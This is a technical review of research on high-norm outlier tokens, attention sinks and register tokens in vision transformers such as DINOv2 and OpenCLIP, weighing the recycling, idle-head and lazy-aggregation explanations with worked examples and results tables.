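$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\; k']}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

These two vectors are the same for every image. They are the key and value of an extra token that had held the outlier activations, averaged over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no token in any layer had an abnormally long vector. For this task, then, OpenCLIP needed only a constant target for its heads to attend to, not long patch tokens.

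### Why a few huge coordinates produce the same key

Layer normalisation explains how an outlier token can become such a target. Before each attention step, it transforms every coordinate $x_i$ of a token as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + c_i$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own coordinates, and $g_i$ and $c_i$ are the learned scale and offset. Take a token with only four coordinates and leave out the scale and offset for now. The first two rows below have one huge coordinate and opposite values in the other three. The last two rows have the same contents without the huge coordinate.

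| Token before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|
| (100, 1, −1, 0.5) | (1.73, −0.56, −0.60, −0.57) |
| (100, −1, 1, −0.5) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.55, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, −1, 0.5) | (0.76, 0.76, −1.68, 0.15) |
| (1, −1, 1, −0.5) | (0.98, −1.26, 0.98, −0.70) |

For the first token, the mean is 25.1 and the standard deviation is 43.2. The huge coordinate determines almost all of both numbers, so the two outlier tokens are nearly identical after normalisation, even though their other coordinates were opposite. The ordinary tokens remain very different. A key is a linear map of the normalised token, so the two outliers also have nearly the same key, as long as the map doesn't greatly magnify the small differences between them.

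Real tokens have many more coordinates. In a vector with 768 coordinates, most of them around 1 in size, normalisation reduces a coordinate of 100 to about 26.7. The highest possible value is 27.7, so raising the coordinate from 100 to 1,000 would add only about 1. The other coordinates shrink to about 0.27, roughly a quarter of their former size.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in language models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. After normalisation, tokens with extreme coordinates pointed in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarities were close to 1), and their keys occupied only one or two dimensions of a head's key space.

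A constant key attracts attention only if the queries match it. Write $k^*$ for the constant key and $\bar q$ for the average query in a head. The score that any query $q$ gives to the outlier is

$$q \cdot k^* = \bar q \cdot k^* + (q - \bar q)\cdot k^*$$

If training has made the first term large, every query gives the outlier a high score, and the second term, which depends on the particular query, hardly matters. Sun and colleagues observed that in heads with a dominant token, ordinary queries lay closer to that token's key than to the keys of other tokens. In the remaining heads they did not, and attention followed the content.

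The softmax exponentiates the scaled scores, so a token with a high enough score can take most of the attention. If 196 other tokens have equal scores, a token whose score is 5.3 higher receives half of the total weight, and one whose score is 7.5 higher receives 90%.

### Predicting the direction from the weights

Wang and colleagues noticed that the outliers in DINOv2-giant point in almost the same direction for every image, and asked whether the weights alone determine that direction. Their idea comes from the power method in linear algebra. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix generally turns it towards the direction the matrix stretches most, whatever its starting point, and lengthens it if the stretch is greater than one.

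A transformer layer is not a matrix, so Wang and colleagues had to approximate it by one. They supposed that the input consists of a single token. The softmax over one token always gives a weight of 1, which reduces attention to a fixed linear map. They ignored the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation, and they replaced the non-linear part of the MLP with the linear map that best fitted its outputs on 100,000 random inputs. With $A$ for the linear part of the attention block and $C$ for that of the MLP, a layer becomes

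$$x \mapsto (I + C)(I + A)\,x + f = Ex + f$$

The identity matrices $I$ represent the residual connections, and $f$ collects the constants. The combined matrix for all layers up to layer $i$ is $G_i = E_i E_{i-1}\cdots E_0$. Wang and colleagues predict that the outliers point along its *leading left singular vector*, the output direction in which the matrix stretches its inputs most.

They compared this prediction with the average direction of real outliers in 500 ImageNet photographs. When they used a single attention block at a time, the two directions were less than 40 degrees apart in every layer after layer 19. An angle that small is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a space with so many coordinates are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. The combined matrix gave a better prediction, which was very close to the real direction after layer 20 but less accurate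 in layers 15 to 19, where the outliers first form.

They also limited the singular values of every linear layer's weights to 2.0, 1.5 or 1.3, and the outliers became shorter and fewer as the limit fell. The rest of the feature map also seemed to deteriorate at the lowest limits, so this is only crude evidence that large singular values produce the outliers.

The analysis predicts the direction of the outliers but not their location. Every patch token passes through the same matrices, so a purely linear network would push all of them towards the leading direction. In DINOv2-giant, however, only about 2% of the tokens become outliers. Register neurons could explain why so few do, because these neurons are highly active at only a few patches. The two findings may concern the same weights, since a few neurons with large output vectors along shared coordinates could largely determine the leading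 singular vector. Comparing the predicted direction with the output vectors of register neurons in the same model would test this.

### Whether the tokens depend on the image

Lappe and Giese explain why Wang and colleagues, who measured angles, and Darcet and colleagues, who used linear probes, reached opposite conclusions about whether outliers hold image information. Lappe and Giese examined the tokens that enter the last layer of DINOv2-giant with registers. The same register had the longest vector for every image, by an order of magnitude, and the average cosine similarity of that vector between images was 0.9989. That is an angle of about 2.7 degrees, smaller than the 5.5 degrees that Wang and colleagues measured for patch outliers.

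Lappe and Giese then plotted the coordinates of this register and found that a few extreme ones dominate the vector, and therefore the cosine similarity. After layer normalisation, these coordinates were much smaller relative to the rest. The learned scale $g_i$ can cause this change because it is a separate number for each coordinate, whereas dividing by the standard deviation shrinks all coordinates by the same factor.

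In the four-coordinate example, the learned scale and offset can separate the two normalised outliers, which had a cosine similarity of 0.9994. Suppose the scale is 0.01 for the huge coordinate and 20 for the others, and the offset adds 11.5 to each of the others. The tokens become (0.02, 0.34, −0.59, 0.11) and (0.02, −0.43, 0.49, −0.20), with a cosine similarity of −0.97. They now point in nearly opposite directions and again reflect what each token held. A wide vector would need far less extreme settings, because its subtracted mean is small and its content shrinks much less.

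This and the explanation of the constant key can both hold, even though that explanation depends on the huge coordinates dominating after normalisation. Keys and values come from different learned matrices. The key matrix can amplify the dominant coordinates again, so that the token attracts the same queries in every image, while the value matrix gives them little weight and passes on the image-dependent part. The token's key would then be nearly constant while its value changed from image to image. Measuring how much each varies between images would test this.

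There is some evidence that the registers pass image content to the CLS token. Lappe and Giese recomputed the last layer's output for the CLS token using only the registers, and then using only the patches. In DINOv2-giant, the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was, which would be hard to explain if the registers sent the CLS token the same vectors for every image. This adds to the evidence against Wang and colleagues' view that these tokens hold no image information, at least in that model.

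OpenCLIP-Base may differ, because its zero-shot classification accuracy recovered fully with a constant key and value. Any image information in its outliers was therefore unnecessary for that task. This doesn't contradict the probes, but it makes it less likely that every model with bright spots uses them to store image information.

### Heads with nothing to add

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) proposed an explanation for why training produces such a target. They were studying a problem with storing a network's numbers in only 8 bits, which engineers often do to save memory and energy. A few extreme values make this inaccurate, because the available steps then have to cover a huge range.

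In their explanation, some heads have nothing useful to add for some tokens. The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head can't leave a token unchanged by giving out no weight. It can come close by putting nearly all of its weight on tokens with little content and small value vectors, which makes the weighted average close to zero. The residual connection then carries the token forward almost unchanged.

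To concentrate its attention on one token, a head must give nearly zero weight to all the others. If the other 196 tokens have equal scores and together receive only 1% of the attention, the favoured token's score must be 9.9 higher than theirs. Layer normalisation limits the size of the inputs to these scores. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the preceding MLP therefore has to produce very large values for the gap to survive normalisation. Because softmax would need an infinite gap to produce exact zeros, the training signal keeps pushing the gap wider, and these outliers grow as training continues.

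They first saw the pattern in BERT, a language model, where more than 97% of the outliers occurred at separators and punctuation marks. They then examined ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer with 22 million parameters. Most outliers in the output of layer 11 were at uninformative patches, often in the background. A head in layer 12 put most of its attention on the same patches. Their value vectors were on average distinctly smaller than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT.

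These observations fit the explanation but don't establish it, so Bondarenko and colleagues changed the attention mechanism and trained new models. *Clipped softmax* stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at zero and one:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, any weight below 2.9% becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 197 tokens gives each about 0.5%, so it can output zero without a special target. *Gated attention* keeps the ordinary softmax but multiplies the head's output for each token by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. The table shows the results for ViT-S/16. The third column gives the largest value in the attention layers' outputs, averaged over the validation images, and the last gives the accuracy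 after conversion to 8 bits.

| Attention | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Largest value | Accuracy with 8 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 80.75 | 359 | 69.24 |
| Clipped softmax | 80.89 | 73.7 | 79.77 |
| Gated attention | 81.01 | 79.8 | 79.82 |

Both changes reduced the extreme values by more than three-quarters without lowering accuracy. In BERT, the reduction seems to come from letting attention weights reach exactly zero. The largest value was 735 with the ordinary softmax, 741 when weights could reach exactly one but not zero, and 20 when they could reach zero. These results are good evidence that extreme values arise because ordinary attention cannot easily leave a token's representation unchanged.

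Bondarenko and colleagues tested only one vision model, a small one, and trained each version only twice. On OPT, another language model, clipped softmax lowered the largest value but worsened the predictions, and they could not explain why. Smaller outliers also don't guarantee an even attention map, since a head with clipped softmax can still put all its weight on one patch.

The idle-head account also seems to conflict with the idea that outliers store image information. An outlier's value vector must be small for a head that attends to it in order to add nothing, but substantial for a head that retrieves information from it. Both could happen in one model, even with the same token, because each head has its own value matrix. A map averaged over heads would show the same bright spot either way.

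### The parallel with language models

An *attention sink* is a token that many other tokens attend to heavily, whatever the input contains. *Massive activations* are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. Both terms come from work on language models, where massive activations are more extreme. Jiang and colleagues report values below about 500 in vision transformers, while in language models they can be 10,000 times the average activation.

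*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts background patches in vision transformers among the sinks. By its numerical test, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average by a large factor, for example 1,000. That factor suits long texts but not an image with 197 tokens. Each token gives out a total weight of one, so tokens receive one on average and at most 197. The survey also defines sinks as uninformative, which would exclude outliers that hold image information, however much attention they receive.

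Massive activations seem to develop similarly in language and vision models. In the Llama and Qwen language models, Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks add the extreme values, the residual connections carry them through the middle layers, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards. DINOv2-Large follows the same pattern, but its massive activations appear much later in the network, at layer 17.

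The explanation of which token becomes a sink in language models doesn't apply to vision transformers. In the seven language models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first in the text. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Patches in a vision transformer all attend to each other, so no patch is restricted to attending only to itself.

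Experiments on language models also show that sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and measured the largest activation and the *sink ratio*, a measure of how widespread sinks are. With the usual normalisation, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio was 46.0%. Adding another normalisation at the end of each block reduced the activation to 520 but left the ratio at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately reduced the activation to 153 and raised the ratio to 61.0%. Prediction quality hardly changed. Huge coordinates are therefore one way to give a token a constant key that draws attention, and training can produce others. If the same is true of vision transformers, a method that shortens the long vectors may leave some bright spots in place.

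*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations in language models develop because attention sinks destabilise training. When many tokens attend to one token, the training signal concentrates there as well. The model would learn massive activations to dampen that signal, since normalisation makes the output less sensitive to changes in a long vector. A modified training procedure suppressed the massive activations but kept the sinks, which fits this explanation. The idle-head account instead holds that large values develop because heads need a sink, though both mechanisms could operate together.

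Work from 2025 supports parts of this picture for vision models. Jiang and colleagues repeated their analysis on DINOv2-Large, where fewer than 25 neurons in layer 17 were consistently very active at the strongest outlier. Editing 45 neurons moved the spots, as editing neurons had in OpenCLIP. They also found register neurons in the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, where they used 100 of about 100,000 neurons. They examined only neurons and caution that attention layers or position embeddings may also help create the outliers. The 2026 experiments that separate sinks from massive activations used language models, and the retraining evidence on idle heads in vision transformers still comes from the 2023 test on ViT-S/16.

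## Why background patches are the ones affected

In most photographs the long vectors lie on sky, walls or grass, although Jiang and colleagues could move them to any patch they chose. The vectors' usual position must therefore depend on what activates the register neurons there. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why this happens on background. One is that background patches are easy to do without, and the other is that there are so many of them.

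### Recycling and lazy aggregation

Darcet and colleagues' recycling hypothesis is that large models, after enough training, reuse redundant patch tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. Training would favour storage in uniform areas such as plain sky, where overwriting a token loses almost nothing, over distinctive areas such as a dog's eye, where it loses information no other token has. They consider this storage a problem only because it happens in patch tokens, which lose their local content.

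*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, CVPR 2026) proposes that background patches light up because of *lazy aggregation*. Labels and captions describe the whole image, so they don't indicate which patches show the object. Attention lets every patch take in information from every other patch, and most patches in a typical photograph are background. The paper argues that the easiest way to reduce the training error is therefore to spread the object's meaning over the many background tokens and build the image summary from those.

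The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Question | Recycling | Lazy aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| When in training does the effect appear? | Late | From the start |
| Which models have it? | Large, well-trained ones | Any with image-level training and unrestricted attention |
| Which background patches does it affect? | Uniform ones | Background in general |
| What do registers do? | Remove it | Leave it largely in place |

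The high-norm tokens in DINOv2 fit the recycling account well. They appear after the first third of training, in the larger models, on patches that resemble their neighbours. But the idle-head account also predicts that they appear on uniform patches, because a head that has no useful update to make must direct its attention to tokens with little content. Location alone is therefore not enough to choose between the two accounts.

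### The patch score and Point-in-Box

Shi and colleagues did not start from attention weights or norms. They defined a *patch score*, the cosine similarity between a patch token and the CLS token after the last layer:

$$S_p = \frac{x_p \cdot x_{\mathrm{CLS}}}{\lVert x_p \rVert\,\lVert x_{\mathrm{CLS}} \rVert}$$

They call a background patch with a high score an artefact, which is not the same as a bright spot in an attention map. Their second measure, *Point-in-Box*, uses ImageNet validation images with one annotated object. It is the percentage of these images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's box.

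Vision transformers were compared with ResNet, a convolutional network that combines neighbouring positions through small filters and has no attention. ResNet usually summarises an image by averaging its features over all positions, and this average replaces the CLS token in the formula.

| Model | High-norm tokens | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained on labels | No | 68.4 |
| ViT, trained on labels | Yes | 42.7 |
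| ViT with registers | No | 41.5 |
| DINO, ResNet version | No | 71.1 |
| DINO, ViT version | No | 45.3 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet version | No | 53.9 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT version | Yes | 39.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT with registers | No | 37.6 |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens but did not raise Point-in-Box. Shi and colleagues conclude that high-norm tokens are not the root cause of high scores on background patches, and the table supports this.

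A score of 42.7 is less clear evidence of a preference for background. The chance that a randomly picked patch lands in the box is roughly the share of the image that the box covers. According to an earlier draft of the paper, Shi and Yang's *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, irrelevant background makes up more than half of the image, so chance could easily be around 40%. The distribution of patch scores in a label-trained ViT-B/16 is better evidence, because background patches dominate the high end and object patches tend to score lower.

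The claim about timing is uncertain for the same reason. As the model's accuracy rose from 10% to 60% during training, Point-in-Box rose only from 0.42 to 0.44 and stayed below ResNet's throughout. Shi and colleagues infer that object information spreads into the background from the start of training. But a score that starts near chance and stays there could also mean that final patch tokens never become comparable with the CLS token. Measuring Point-in-Box in an untrained network would show whether training produces the low score.

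### Masking the highest-scoring patches

If high-scoring patches are mostly background, the model should be able to classify images without them. Shi and colleagues ranked each image's patches by score, masked some in the input, and reran the label-trained ViT-B/16.

Masking up to 70% of the patches, highest-scoring first, did not reduce accuracy, and at some masking levels it raised accuracy by as much as 1.2 points. Masking the lowest-scoring patches first reduced accuracy by up to about 60 points. Shi and Yang's draft also includes a control that masks patches in random order. On its chart, accuracy under heavy masking is about 81% with the highest-scoring patches masked first, 70% with random order and 22% with the lowest-scoring patches masked first. Accuracy therefore depends less on the high-scoring patches than on patches chosen at random.

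Masking the ViT's high-scoring patches did not lower its accuracy, so the model does not generally depend on the pixels in those patches. This rules out reading "shortcut" to mean that the ViT recognises objects by their surroundings. A background token can resemble the image summary without the model relying on the background pixels beneath it. The information in the token probably came from the object through attention.

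The experiment does not show whether the model needs the background *tokens*. Shi and colleagues masked patches of the picture, which, as described here, changes the pixels but leaves a token at every position. A blanked patch is uniform, so under the recycling hypothesis its token would be well suited to storing information. To test whether the summary depends on these tokens, a researcher would have to delete them from the sequence or stop the CLS token from attending to them.

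The result is also an average over ImageNet, where photographs usually centre on one object, so the model may still rely on background for particular classes. The ranking used patch scores, not attention weights, so masking the bright spots of an attention map would be a separate experiment.

### Larger patches and narrower attention

Shi and colleagues then tried to test the two supposed causes of lazy aggregation separately. To test the first, image-level supervision, they trained a ViT-Base with patches of 28 by 28 pixels instead of 16 by 16. The larger patches absorbed small areas of background, which lowered the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.

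This is weak evidence about supervision, because the labels stayed the same while the number of tokens fell from 196 to 64 and each token had to represent more detail. The measure may also favour large patches if it counts a patch as inside the object's box whenever any part of the patch overlaps it. In a 224-pixel image divided into 16-pixel patches, a 112-pixel square box typically touches 8 of 14 columns and 8 of 14 rows, so a random patch overlaps it 33% of the time. With 28-pixel patches, the box touches 5 of 8 in each direction, and the chance rises to 39%. Under that rule, most of an eight-point gain could come from patch size. Counting a patch only when its centre is inside the box would remove this bias.

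Shi and Yang's draft also attributes larger models' greater trouble with artefacts to patch size, since ViT-Base usually has 16-pixel patches and ViT-Large 14-pixel ones. DINOv2 is a counterexample because all its released models, from Small to giant, use 14-pixel patches, but only some have high-norm tokens.

Shi and colleagues tested the second cause, unrestricted attention, by training versions of ViT-Small in which some or all layers could attend only within small windows.

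| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

Restricting attention everywhere raised Point-in-Box by 9.7 points and lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. This fits the idea that object information reaches distant background through long-range attention. It fits the recycling explanation equally well, because a token that receives information only from nearby patches can't store a summary of the whole image.

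Swin provides some independent evidence that attention range matters. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that Swin's windowed attention makes high-norm tokens more likely to cluster on meaningful regions. But Swin still has high-norm tokens, so limiting the range of attention seems to affect where they occur more than whether they occur.

### LaSt-ViT

Shi and colleagues propose a remedy called LaSt-ViT (short for LazyStrike ViT). After the last layer, it replaces the usual CLS token, which serves as the network's summary of the image, with one computed from selected patch tokens. The network has to be trained with this change.

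The selection works on each coordinate separately. LaSt-ViT treats the $D$ numbers in a patch token as a signal and uses a Fourier transform to split it into slow and fast variations along the list. It keeps mainly the slow ones and transforms the result back, which gives a smoothed token $\hat{x}_i$ for patch $i$. Coordinate $j$ then gets a *stability score*:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{|\hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}$$

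Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If smoothing changes a value from 2.0 to 1.9, the score is about 19. If it changes the value from 2.0 to 0.5, the score is about 0.33. For each coordinate, LaSt-ViT averages the original values of the $K$ patches with the highest scores, so different coordinates can come from different patches. A patch's vote count is the number of coordinates for which it is selected. After training, the patches with the most votes lie mainly on objects.

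Shi and colleagues expect the values in an object patch to vary less from one coordinate to the next than those in a background patch. This rationale is doubtful for an ordinary ViT, because its coordinates have no natural order. Reordering them, along with the matching weights, would change the frequencies but not the network's output. The filter can become meaningful only because the network trains with it. The draft calls it a high-pass filter, which keeps the fast variations, whereas the published paper calls it low-pass.

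The gains are still large. Point-in-Box rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for the label-trained ViT, from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP, and from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO (DINO's starting score was 45.3 in the earlier comparison). Shi and colleagues also report that the high-norm tokens disappeared. In one segmentation test on PASCAL VOC, they labelled each patch by comparing its token with class names. The average overlap with the reference outlines rose from 49.0% to 75.0% for CLIP ViT-B/16, and from 17.1% to 72.4% for the Large model.

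The change also helps models trained without captions. When Shi and colleagues turned patch scores into object masks, the change raised the score of a ViT-Small trained on labels from 29.5 to 41.9, approaching the 47.7 that DINO scored without it. The change raised DINO's own score to 55.1.

A comparison of pooling methods for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 helps to identify which part of the method matters. The last two columns give segmentation overlap.

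| How the model forms its summary | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Largest value in each coordinate | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| LaSt-ViT, best patch per coordinate | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| LaSt-ViT, best 98 of 196 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |
| LaSt-ViT, all 196 | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

Averaging all the patches barely helps, so the gain comes from leaving some of them out. Taking the largest value in each coordinate achieves 94% of the improvement on VOC and about 60% on COCO. This may be because the stability score also tends to rank large positive values high, since its numerator keeps its sign. The experiment therefore supports selective pooling in general more than it supports the Fourier criterion.

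### Whether lazy aggregation explains the bright spots

DINO is the clearest evidence that high patch scores and bright spots in the attention map are separate phenomena. Its ViT version has no high-norm tokens, and its attention maps outline objects, yet its Point-in-Box score is only 45.3. This means that in more than half of the images, the patch with the highest patch score lies outside the object's box.

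The patch score compares two tokens after the last layer, whereas an attention weight compares a query with a key before that layer moves information between tokens. Two tokens can therefore become similar without attending to each other. If a patch of grass and the CLS token both gather information from the dog, their vectors may point in similar directions even if the grass had no weight in the CLS token's attention. A high patch score therefore doesn't show that the CLS token used the patch.

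Shi and colleagues regard high-norm tokens as a later sign of lazy aggregation. Their best evidence is that LaSt-ViT eliminates high-norm tokens and improves the patch scores at the same time. But LaSt-ViT also changes what patch tokens are trained to do, because it builds the summary directly from them. Under the recycling hypothesis, overwriting them would then do more harm, so both explanations can account for the result.

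The training methods of DINO and DINOv2 are harder to reconcile with the idea that lazy aggregation causes high-norm tokens. DINOv2 adds the iBOT objective, which trains the network to predict the content of masked patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues credit this objective with helping DINOv2's tokens retain local information. If a lack of patch-level training caused high-norm tokens, DINO should be more affected than DINOv2, but the tokens appear in DINOv2, though the models also differ in other ways.

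Lazy aggregation is therefore a reasonable explanation for why patch tokens match the image summary in the wrong places. Recycling has more direct support as an explanation for the bright spots, but it doesn't explain how the early layers activate register neurons at uniform patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues also consider the underlying cause an open question.

### The same patch in a different crop

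If uniform pixels were enough to make a patch an outlier, the same patches should become outliers whenever they appear. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by enlarging each image slightly and taking two crops, the second shifted one patch right and one patch down. For a 14 by 14 grid, the crops share a 13 by 13 block of patches with identical pixels. Only the positions of these patches in the grid and the strip of image around the edge differ.

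The outliers moved, and Ro and colleagues measured how far using the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance attention weight must travel to turn one map into the other. They computed it in patch widths, separately for outliers and the remaining patches, and averaged it over heads and 1,000 images.

| Model | Other patches | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.33 | 4.41 |
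| DINOv2-Base | 0.61 | 6.96 |
| DeiT-III Base | 0.38 | 5.97 |
| SigLIP2-Base | 3.75 | 7.18 |

SigLIP2 is another model trained on images and text. The gap between the columns probably overstates the difference in stability, because outlier attention falls on a few patches and one outlier changing position can move much of it. Still, the outlier distances are large. Outliers that stayed at the same grid positions while the image moved would have shifted by only 1.4 patch widths relative to the picture. On a 13 by 13 grid, two random points are about 6.8 patch widths apart on average, so the 5.39 for CLIP-B/16 suggests substantial rearrangement.

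Ro and colleagues conclude that being an outlier is not an intrinsic property of a patch. This needn't contradict the recycling explanation, because a large sky contains dozens of almost equally redundant patches and the network turns only a few into outliers. A slight change in context could therefore change which ones. A stricter test would be whether the new outliers also lie on uniform patches. If they do, a patch must be redundant to become an outlier, and context determines which of the redundant patches the network uses.

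Ro and colleagues found outliers in DINOv2-Base when they measured norms in the second-to-last layer, with a cutoff of 100. Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues had found none in this model, but they examined the final output. If the last layer shortens the long vectors in DINOv2-Base, as it does in DINOv2-Large, the apparent model size threshold for outliers may partly reflect where researchers measured the norms. That would weaken the recycling hypothesis's prediction that only large models have outliers, but not the link between outliers and redundant patches.

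### What sparse autoencoders find in the outlier tokens

Two studies from 2026 used sparse autoencoders to examine what outlier tokens contain. Varma and colleagues propose a *texture sink* hypothesis, in which high-norm tokens mainly carry texture and background structure. Ro and colleagues instead associate outliers with features that depend on the wider image.

The texture labels are weak evidence against the idea that outliers hold global information, because of how they were made. For each feature, Varma and colleagues found the nine patch tokens that activated it most, cut out the corresponding pieces of the image, and used Gemma 3, a model that processes images and text, to describe them. If a token on the sky held a summary of an aeroplane, Gemma would still receive a picture of sky. Labelling the features this way assumes that a token represents its own patch, which is the point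 in dispute. As a cross-check, Varma and colleagues projected the tokens' activations into CLIP's representation space and found a similar organisation. That evidence is more relevant because it doesn't depend on captions of the patches.

Their choice of DINOv2-Small is also a problem because its final output has no separate group of outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the longest 2% of tokens in that output came from patches less similar to their neighbours than ordinary patches, the reverse of the pattern in DINOv2-giant.

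Varma and colleagues also compared outliers with registers. Removing the five most active features hardly affected outliers, but for registers it reduced the similarity between original and altered representations by 48.17%. Varma and colleagues interpret this as a difference in function. However, removing the five *least* active register features reduced the similarity by nearly as much, 47.05%, so the features' content can't explain most of the effect. They acknowledge this and attribute the drop to a general failure that occurs once enough of the registers are disrupted.

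Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) argue in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* that tests that set registers to zero exaggerate how much the model depends on their content. Zeroing the registers in DINOv2-Base lowered classification accuracy from 74.5% to 55.2%, but a zero vector is an unusual input for the later layers and can disrupt them regardless of what information it replaced. The result from Varma and colleagues may have a similar problem, although they zeroed features instead of whole tokens.

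Ro and colleagues used no captions. They trained sparse autoencoders on patch tokens from three CLIP models and gave every feature a *contextual dependency score*. To compute it, they took the five images that activated the feature most, made the two shifted crops, and measured how far the feature's activation moved, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. They classed features that stayed on the same content as local and those that moved as global. In CLIP-B/16, 7,247 of 24,576 features were global.

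Outlier tokens activated the global features far more strongly than the local ones. In CLIP-B/16, their average activations were 83.5 for global features and 10.4 for local ones, compared with 1.7 and 31.5 for ordinary tokens. This doesn't by itself prove that outliers summarise the image. Outliers move between crops, so a feature that only marks a token as an outlier would also move and count as global, even if it were identical in every image.

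A better test of content is to remove each group of features and train a linear classifier on the remaining patch representations. The table gives ImageNet accuracy.

| Model | Original (%) | Global features removed (%) | Local features removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 74.82 | 75.54 | 64.86 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 80.82 | 81.28 | 78.30 |
| CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels | 80.69 | 82.11 | 82.89 |

Removing the global features slightly improved accuracy in every model, so the classifier didn't need them. This is compatible with the linear probes, in which outlier tokens predicted the image's label well, because removing information from one place has little effect if it also exists elsewhere. In the model with the largest input, accuracy was even higher without the local features, which suggests that the global ones contain considerable class information. The evidence isn't conclusive, because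 the representation also retained whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.

Results from the same CLIP model may reconcile the texture findings with the global ones. Its outlier tokens activated global features strongly, at 173.7, but also activated local features more than ordinary tokens did, at 89.3 compared with 50.9. Ro and colleagues think that many of these local features describe background regions. An outlier can therefore contain traces of the sky or wall beneath it along with information from the rest of the image. Finding texture in an outlier would contradict the global account only if the outlier also lacked image-wide information, which Varma and colleagues did not test.

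## Removing the artefacts with register tokens

Outlier tokens spoil an attention map because each one occupies a place on the patch grid. Darcet and colleagues therefore added tokens that belong to no patch, called *registers*, so that high-norm vectors and heavy attention could stay outside the map. Memory Transformers, a 2020 language architecture, had already used similar extra tokens to improve translation.

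### Trained registers

The network adds the registers to the sequence right after it turns the patches into vectors. Like the CLS token, each register starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image. A ViT-Base with 196 patches and four registers therefore processes 201 tokens. In every layer, the registers and the other tokens attend to each other. After the last layer, the network discards the registers and outputs only the CLS and patch tokens, during both training and inference.

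The training objective does not use the registers' outputs directly. Gradients reach the registers only through the tokens that attend to them, so the network learns to store information in a register only if that helps the CLS token or the patch tokens. The registers are discarded after the last layer because the other tokens have already taken in the useful information, and keeping them would add output vectors that have no position in the image.

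The success of registers is consistent with both the recycling account and the idle-head account, so it doesn't settle which is right. A register can store information without destroying local content, and its constant starting vector makes it an easy target for idle heads.

Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III Base, OpenCLIP Base and DINOv2-Large with and without registers. With registers, none of the three models had norm outliers among its output patch tokens. In DINOv2, all the high-norm tokens were now registers.

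The registers also took over the information held in the outliers. Without registers, a linear probe on DINOv2 identified the type of aeroplane 73.3% of the time from an outlier token and 15.5% of the time from a normal patch token. With one register, there were no outliers to test, but the probe was 71.1% accurate when applied to the register. Its accuracy changed little on normal patches, from 15.5% to 14.5%, and on the CLS token, from 84.6% to 85.2%. Position and pixel probes on normal patches also gave almost the same results with four registers as with none. Any improvement in the patch features probably comes mainly from the few patches that would otherwise have become outliers.

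Registers also seem to make the patch tokens less dependent on the CLS token. Parodi and colleagues set the CLS token to zero in DINOv2-Base and measured how well the patch tokens still supported segmentation. The score fell by 25.9 points in the model without registers and by no more than 0.6 points with them. Zeroing can exaggerate such dependence, but the same edit did far more damage without registers. In that model, the patch tokens apparently relied on the CLS token either for image-wide information or as something to attend to.

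### Why one register clears the map

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2-Large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots and provided most of the benefit for segmentation and depth estimation. Performance on those two tasks seemed to peak at an intermediate number of registers, but ImageNet accuracy continued to improve with more. The team used four registers in their other experiments. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%, and sixteen increase it by up to 6%.

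A single token can take most of the attention, so a second register isn't needed to receive it, though it may still be useful for holding other information.

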